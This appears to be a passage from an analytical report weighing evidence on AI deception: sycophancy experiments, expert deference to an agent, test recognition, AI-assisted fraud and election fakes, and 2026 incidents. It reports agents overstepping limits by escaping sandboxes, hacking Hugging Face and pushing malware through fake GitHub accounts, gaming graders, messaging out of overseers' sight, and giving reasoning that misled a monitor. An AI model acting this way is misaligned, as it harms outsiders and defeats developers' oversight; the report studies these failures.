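Later work has included experiments on people. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a paper by Rathje and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, whose title is close to the survey's prediction about polarization. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how an assistant's choice of examples could make a user overconfident, even if the user reasons perfectly and the assistant never states a falsehood. If the user believes a hypothesis h, a sycophantic assistant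 draws examples d from p(d|h), the distribution that would hold if h were true, instead of from the real one.

Suppose a computer picks whole numbers at random from 1 to 100, but a user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it picks only even ones. An even number such as 48 has a probability of 1 in 50 if the user's hypothesis is true and 1 in 100 if the computer picks from all the numbers, so each even example doubles the odds in favor of the hypothesis. An assistant that shows the user five even numbers raises the user's confidence in the hypothesis from 50 percent to 97 percent. If the assistant had picked five numbers at random, there would have been a 97 percent chance of at least one odd number, which would have refuted the hypothesis.

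In the same paper's experiment, participants tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. Among the 105 who used an ordinary GPT model, with no instruction to be sycophantic, confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first round and the third. This effect is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and is measured against the participants' own earlier answers. Comparing them with participants who saw random sequences that fitted the true rule is more informative. Those sequences included numbers that the participants' own theories couldn't explain, which the sycophantic versions left out.

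Flattery may also affect how people treat one another. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a personal conflict and then an AI response that either took the user's side or agreed with what most people thought. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Sycophancy made people less inclined to repair the relationship and more inclined to depend on the AI. The researchers checked that their sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary chatbots. But they measured intentions, and someone who feels justified right after a conversation may still apologize the next day.

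Experiments now support a mechanism for persistent false beliefs that the survey only described. They are much further from establishing that political polarization would follow across a whole society, since that would require small effects on individuals to accumulate over years and not cancel out.

### Experts who follow the agent

The survey's most direct evidence for enfeeblement came from the experiment with chess-playing assistants. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, tested deference on a task much closer to professional work. The researchers asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyze data with Claude Code. This is an agent, an AI system that takes actions over many steps, in this case by writing and running code. The participants had to estimate the benefits of an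 advisory program run by a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending it.

In the experiment described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), participants faced four decisions on the way to a final recommendation, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and another was whether large farms should count for more than small ones. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a hidden coin flip determined which option the AI agent would favor. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

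Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. (Wright's Gizmodo report, *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (2026), presents this share of decisions as a share of participants in its subheading.) When people had already chosen the other option, they switched to the agent's in 60 percent of cases. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and with so few participants it could have been chance (p = 0.069).

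When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent of participants repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. This suggests that asking people how much they rely on AI won't reveal much. Participants may still have been aware of the influence, because someone asked to defend a statistical method will normally talk about the method and not about who suggested it.

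The study has other weaknesses. Both options were reasonable, so participants lost nothing by agreeing with the agent, and none of them had a stake in the farms. The researchers compared two agents that each favored a different option, so we don't know whether people would have deferred just as much to a human colleague. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. This matters little for the main effect, which is large, but more for the borderline result on recommendations.

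Park looks right on the central point, since experts handed over decisions to an AI system and rarely acknowledged it. But the survey attributed this kind of deference to flattery and misleading advice. The agent in this experiment had the same effect without either, by giving honest arguments for a position it had been assigned at random. Making AI systems truthful would therefore not be enough to prevent enfeeblement.

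### Playing dead and cheating tests

Deference is also relevant to loss of control, because people who defer to an AI system are less able to notice when it misbehaves. Developers try to catch misbehavior earlier with safety tests. The survey's laboratory example of a system cheating on a safety test is the simulation in which digital organisms "played dead" by multiplying slowly only during the test.

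This can happen even if the behavior starts out rare. Suppose one organism in a thousand slows down only during the test, while the rest are always slow. If it leaves twice as many descendants per generation as each of the others, its line will make up about half the population after ten generations.

The experiment shows that selecting systems with a test can produce systems that are good only at passing that test. A developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes an evaluation takes a similar risk. But the experiment provides little evidence about how often language models cheat, since they would have to detect much subtler signs of a test.

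Even a modest ability to recognize tests would distort the results. If a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks but recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, evaluators would see it misbehave in 1 percent of tests and think it ten times safer than it is. If they made the tests realistic enough that it recognized only half, the figure would rise to 5 percent for the same model. Paul Christiano's remark that AI systems already adjust their behavior when they notice a test is worrying because a low rate of deception in the laboratory could mean either that the model is honest or that it recognized the tests.

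The survey's other experiments on honesty have the opposite problem, since they make deception practically part of the task. In Hoodwinked, a text-based murder game, the killer has to lie to win. OpenAI's models invented alibis and blamed other players, and the more advanced models were generally better at deceiving. In the burglar experiment, many people would consider GPT-4's lie the right answer. Michael Rovatsos's complaint that backstabbing is part of Diplomacy applies to these scenarios too. They are contrived, and a model that lies in a game might never lie to its developers.

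*AI Deception* partly concedes this, saying it is "not so surprising" that systems become deceptive in environments that select for deception. But it argues that developers can create such an environment without meaning to. In one experiment, Meta trained a system to negotiate over a set of items. It learned to feign interest in items it didn't want so that it could later pretend to compromise by giving them up. The researchers reported that it had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". The system had been trained only to get good deals, which many commercial tasks also reward.

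That is a good reply about the origin of deception, but it doesn't help establish the rate, because the experimenters chose how much the model would gain by deceiving. A contrived scenario can show that a model is able to deceive and that certain incentives lead it to do so. Estimating how often it will deceive in actual use also requires knowing how often those incentives arise there.

Researchers cited in the survey found a pattern in a model's internal activity that correlated with truthfulness, then strengthened or weakened it. When they strengthened the pattern, the model named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain even when told to lie. When they weakened it, the model said the highest mountain was in the United States, even though the user had only asked for a fact. Because the researchers changed the pattern directly, these results are evidence that it helps cause honest answers.

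A detector built on such patterns would be valuable because a model could not fool it just by behaving well during a test. In 2023, the survey called these methods preliminary and noted that other researchers had questioned whether some were reliable. It also discussed checking a model's answers for consistency, but a careful liar can be consistent, and training a model to pass such checks might teach it to lie more consistently.

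## What records of real use and incidents show

Police complaints, court cases and companies' incident reports can show that AI played a part in a deception outside the laboratory. They seldom show what would have happened without AI, because nobody can rerun the fraud or election to find out. They are also a poor guide to how often such deception happens, because many victims never report it and some never discover it. Most of the recorded harm came from people who used AI to deceive on purpose. The best-documented cases in which an AI system deceived outsiders without being instructed to are from July 2026.

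### Fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime, first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints referred to AI, or about 2 percent. These complaints accounted for more than $893 million of the $20.877 billion in total losses, or about 4 percent.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and these are expensive with or without AI. IC3 lists them as the costliest type of crime, at $8.6 billion. The higher average therefore doesn't show that AI doubles what a fraudster can steal.

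The count depends on whether the complaint mentions AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and the FBI also thinks the true number could be higher. They are probably right, because someone who spent weeks chatting with a convincing language model has no reason to mention AI. The count will therefore tend to miss the most successful deceptions. But it could also include scams that didn't use AI, if victims blame AI for an ordinary forgery or mention it because the scammer was selling a bogus AI trading program. The figures cover only one year, so they don't yet show a trend.

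In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The other participants were all deepfakes, and the employee transferred about $25 million to the fraudsters.

This is malicious use on the scale that Park and his coauthors feared, though humans did the deceiving. Humans also do the deceiving in most of the techniques that the FBI describes. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake social profiles, cloned voices, forged identification and fake videos of public figures or loved ones. Experiments have shown that a language model can win a target's trust by itself, but the FBI's totals don't show how often criminals use one this way.

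### Elections

In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the call, said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

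The call was close to one of the survey's predictions, that a fake authority would give voters false instructions. Biden still won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, so the call didn't decide the result. His win doesn't show how many people stayed at home because of the call.

Later that year, the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases and argued that, in the rest, the makers could have produced similar content cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, but warned that there was little data on how voters had responded. The 2024 studies are evidence against the more dramatic forecasts, but they don't rule out smaller effects.

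AI was far more visible in the campaign for the November 2026 US midterms. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. By October the project had found 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project considered this an underestimate because AI is hard to detect. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America".

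These ads establish that campaigns used AI fakes and paid to show them widely, but not that anyone believed the fakes or voted differently. A viewer may take the Clinton embrace as a crude cartoon, and a partisan may enjoy the El-Sayed ad without changing sides. The counts also date from before election day, and Dale Leal (2026) noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral effect was still unknown then. To measure it, researchers would have to compare voters who saw an ad with similar voters who didn't.

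Fakes could do harm even if nobody believes them. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters will start to doubt genuine material. One of the survey's commentators recommended "healthy distrust", but this would be harmful if it extended to real footage.

Foreign governments also used chatbots. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an Iranian operation that tried to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, by seven made-up reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write the stories. We know about the operation because OpenAI detected and stopped it.

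Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also tested what popular chatbots tell voters. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, contrary to the concern in Park's survey that models would entrench common myths. But most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. This failure matters more as voters come to rely on chatbots. In a poll reported by Xinhua, one voter in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary.

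### Terrorism

Europol's 2025 report on terrorism describes extremists using generative AI to produce and translate propaganda, which is well short of the hypothetical automated recruiter in the survey. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, raised a concern closer to the survey's in a report published in July 2025. He warned that chatbots might become a new source of radicalization and that it would be hard to hold anybody legally responsible for what the chatbots said.

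On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told police he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika. When he told the chatbot that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. A judge sentenced him to nine years in 2023.

Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, which had no cause of its own, whereas a terrorist organization chooses its recruits and has a cause for them to serve. He had already applied for military and police jobs that might have taken him close to the royal family, and he was suffering from psychosis by the time of the attack. The chatbot went along with what he said, as it might have with a harmless plan. So this looks like sycophancy with a dangerous user, and the way to prevent it is to make chatbots less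 agreeable. Tracking down terrorist recruiters wouldn't have helped. It is impossible to say whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the encouragement.

### Flattery in ordinary use

Sycophancy reached many more people in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users posted examples of the new version praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on standard tests, and users in trials liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

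OpenAI rewarded a system for pleasing people, and its answers became less truthful. This is a very clear example of the mechanism Park and his coauthors describe. However, OpenAI's explanation concerns the model's behavior, and we don't know how many users formed false beliefs or kept them after OpenAI withdrew the system.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and two universities tried to measure something closer to the harm. They used an AI classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort the user's picture of reality or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. The classifier found severe potential for distorting the user's picture of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorting value judgments in about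 one in 2,100, and for leading users to act against their values in about one in 6,000.

These rates are low, but chatbots have many users. If a service handled 10 million conversations a day (an invented figure), one in 1,300 would be about 7,700 a day. Users also tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favorably than others. This is worrying and consistent with the GPT-4o episode, because a company that trains on such ratings would be rewarding the behavior.

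Even so, the study does not measure enfeeblement, because the classifier assessed what a conversation might do to a user, and the researchers mostly could not see what the user went on to believe or do. The study covers one company's chatbot, and the classifier can make mistakes. Cases became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model, its users or their habits of leaving feedback had changed.

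### The fake accounts on GitHub

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

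The worst case began when Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means. It noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a project there that it thought the machine used. It submitted malicious code to the project, which belonged to people with no connection to the test, and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that it told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". When challenged in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

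The agent's behavior toward outsiders plainly meets Park's definition. It tried to give the maintainer false beliefs in order to complete its task, and AISI had never told it to deceive anyone. It also hid evidence of its activity on GitHub from outsiders, which is weaker evidence that it would deceive its developers or testers. Later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left, so some of its work persisted, but its purpose was still to solve the exercise.

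The misbehavior was partly due to a mistake in AISI's instructions, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe that there was no solution within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

Mythos 5 referred to the people as "personas", which leaves it unclear whether it thought they were real. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its progress, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Once about four had been added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed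 "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

These replays show much more than the single conversation in which GPT-4 lied to a TaskRabbit worker, because the attack persisted through many changes to the evidence. An innocent mistake also looks less likely, because six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they said it would harm real people. That result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

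A model may behave well in the replays because it suspects a test, a problem that Park's survey anticipated. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it noticed that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of this comparison because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results.

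### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents did more damage that month while deceiving people less. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents taking a hacking test got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system on July 16. OpenAI worked out four days later that the agents were its own.

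The agents forged credentials and fed Hugging Face's systems a rigged dataset, but these tricks fooled software, and no person was in the GitHub maintainer's position. The agents also passed messages to one another through a channel OpenAI had not authorized. Most of what OpenAI describes is agents getting around controls, which is different from giving the people who run those controls a false belief.

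The cheating itself comes closer to deceiving developers. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they need, so an agent that copies the answer could make OpenAI overestimate its skill. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept hacking because they believed the grader would also check that they had found it by the intended method. It didn't, so days of hacking gained them nothing. These agents were cheating to appear capable, whereas the survey's concern was that systems would cheat on tests to appear safe.

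The incident also provides the best evidence in these records of something like power-seeking. The agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI had cleared it, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gather credentials and access that might help the group. "We've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", one wrote in its reasoning. Park and his coauthors argued that systems would seek power because it helps with almost any goal, and these agents were collecting it for general use. But they were doing so to pass a test, and OpenAI's account gives no sign that they planned to keep control afterwards. OpenAI points instead to training that had rewarded cheating and to tasks that may have been impossible. During the incident, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a set that no OpenAI model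 had ever solved.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic also found that its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic assessed four incidents and judged the most serious to be one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Any outsider who installed the package had taken it for ordinary software, so the incident involved some deception, though nothing like the campaign against the GitHub maintainer.

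Another model, Opus 4.7, recognized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realized the systems were real, but it continued in most of Anthropic's replays. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents and no goals beyond the assigned task. On that evidence, the models acted recklessly but did not deliberately deceive developers or seek lasting power.

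Even so, Mythos 5 gave its developers a false impression. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic concluded that the model had attacked real targets because it believed this. Anthropic has since withdrawn that conclusion. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic now says it relied too heavily on the model's statements about its beliefs. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have made the same mistake, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

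This is close to what the survey calls unfaithful reasoning. Park's definition doesn't require an intention to mislead, so if an explanation regularly reassures the people checking it and lets the task continue, it could count as deception of developers even though nobody found any concealment. But the evidence that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state is weak, and biased reasoning might also have misled the model itself.

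AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in five of its Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic's first report covered 141,006 runs of various models and found three incidents, which took place in six runs, or about one in 23,500. The difference is due more to the tests than to the models, since AISI was running one very hard exercise with open internet access. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, where companies leave the safeguards on and few users request cyberattacks.

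Both figures also depend on someone looking for problems. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in the 2026 incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents. Anthropic's first search missed its fourth incident, which happened in January. The company found it in August while gathering transcripts for outside investigators. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.
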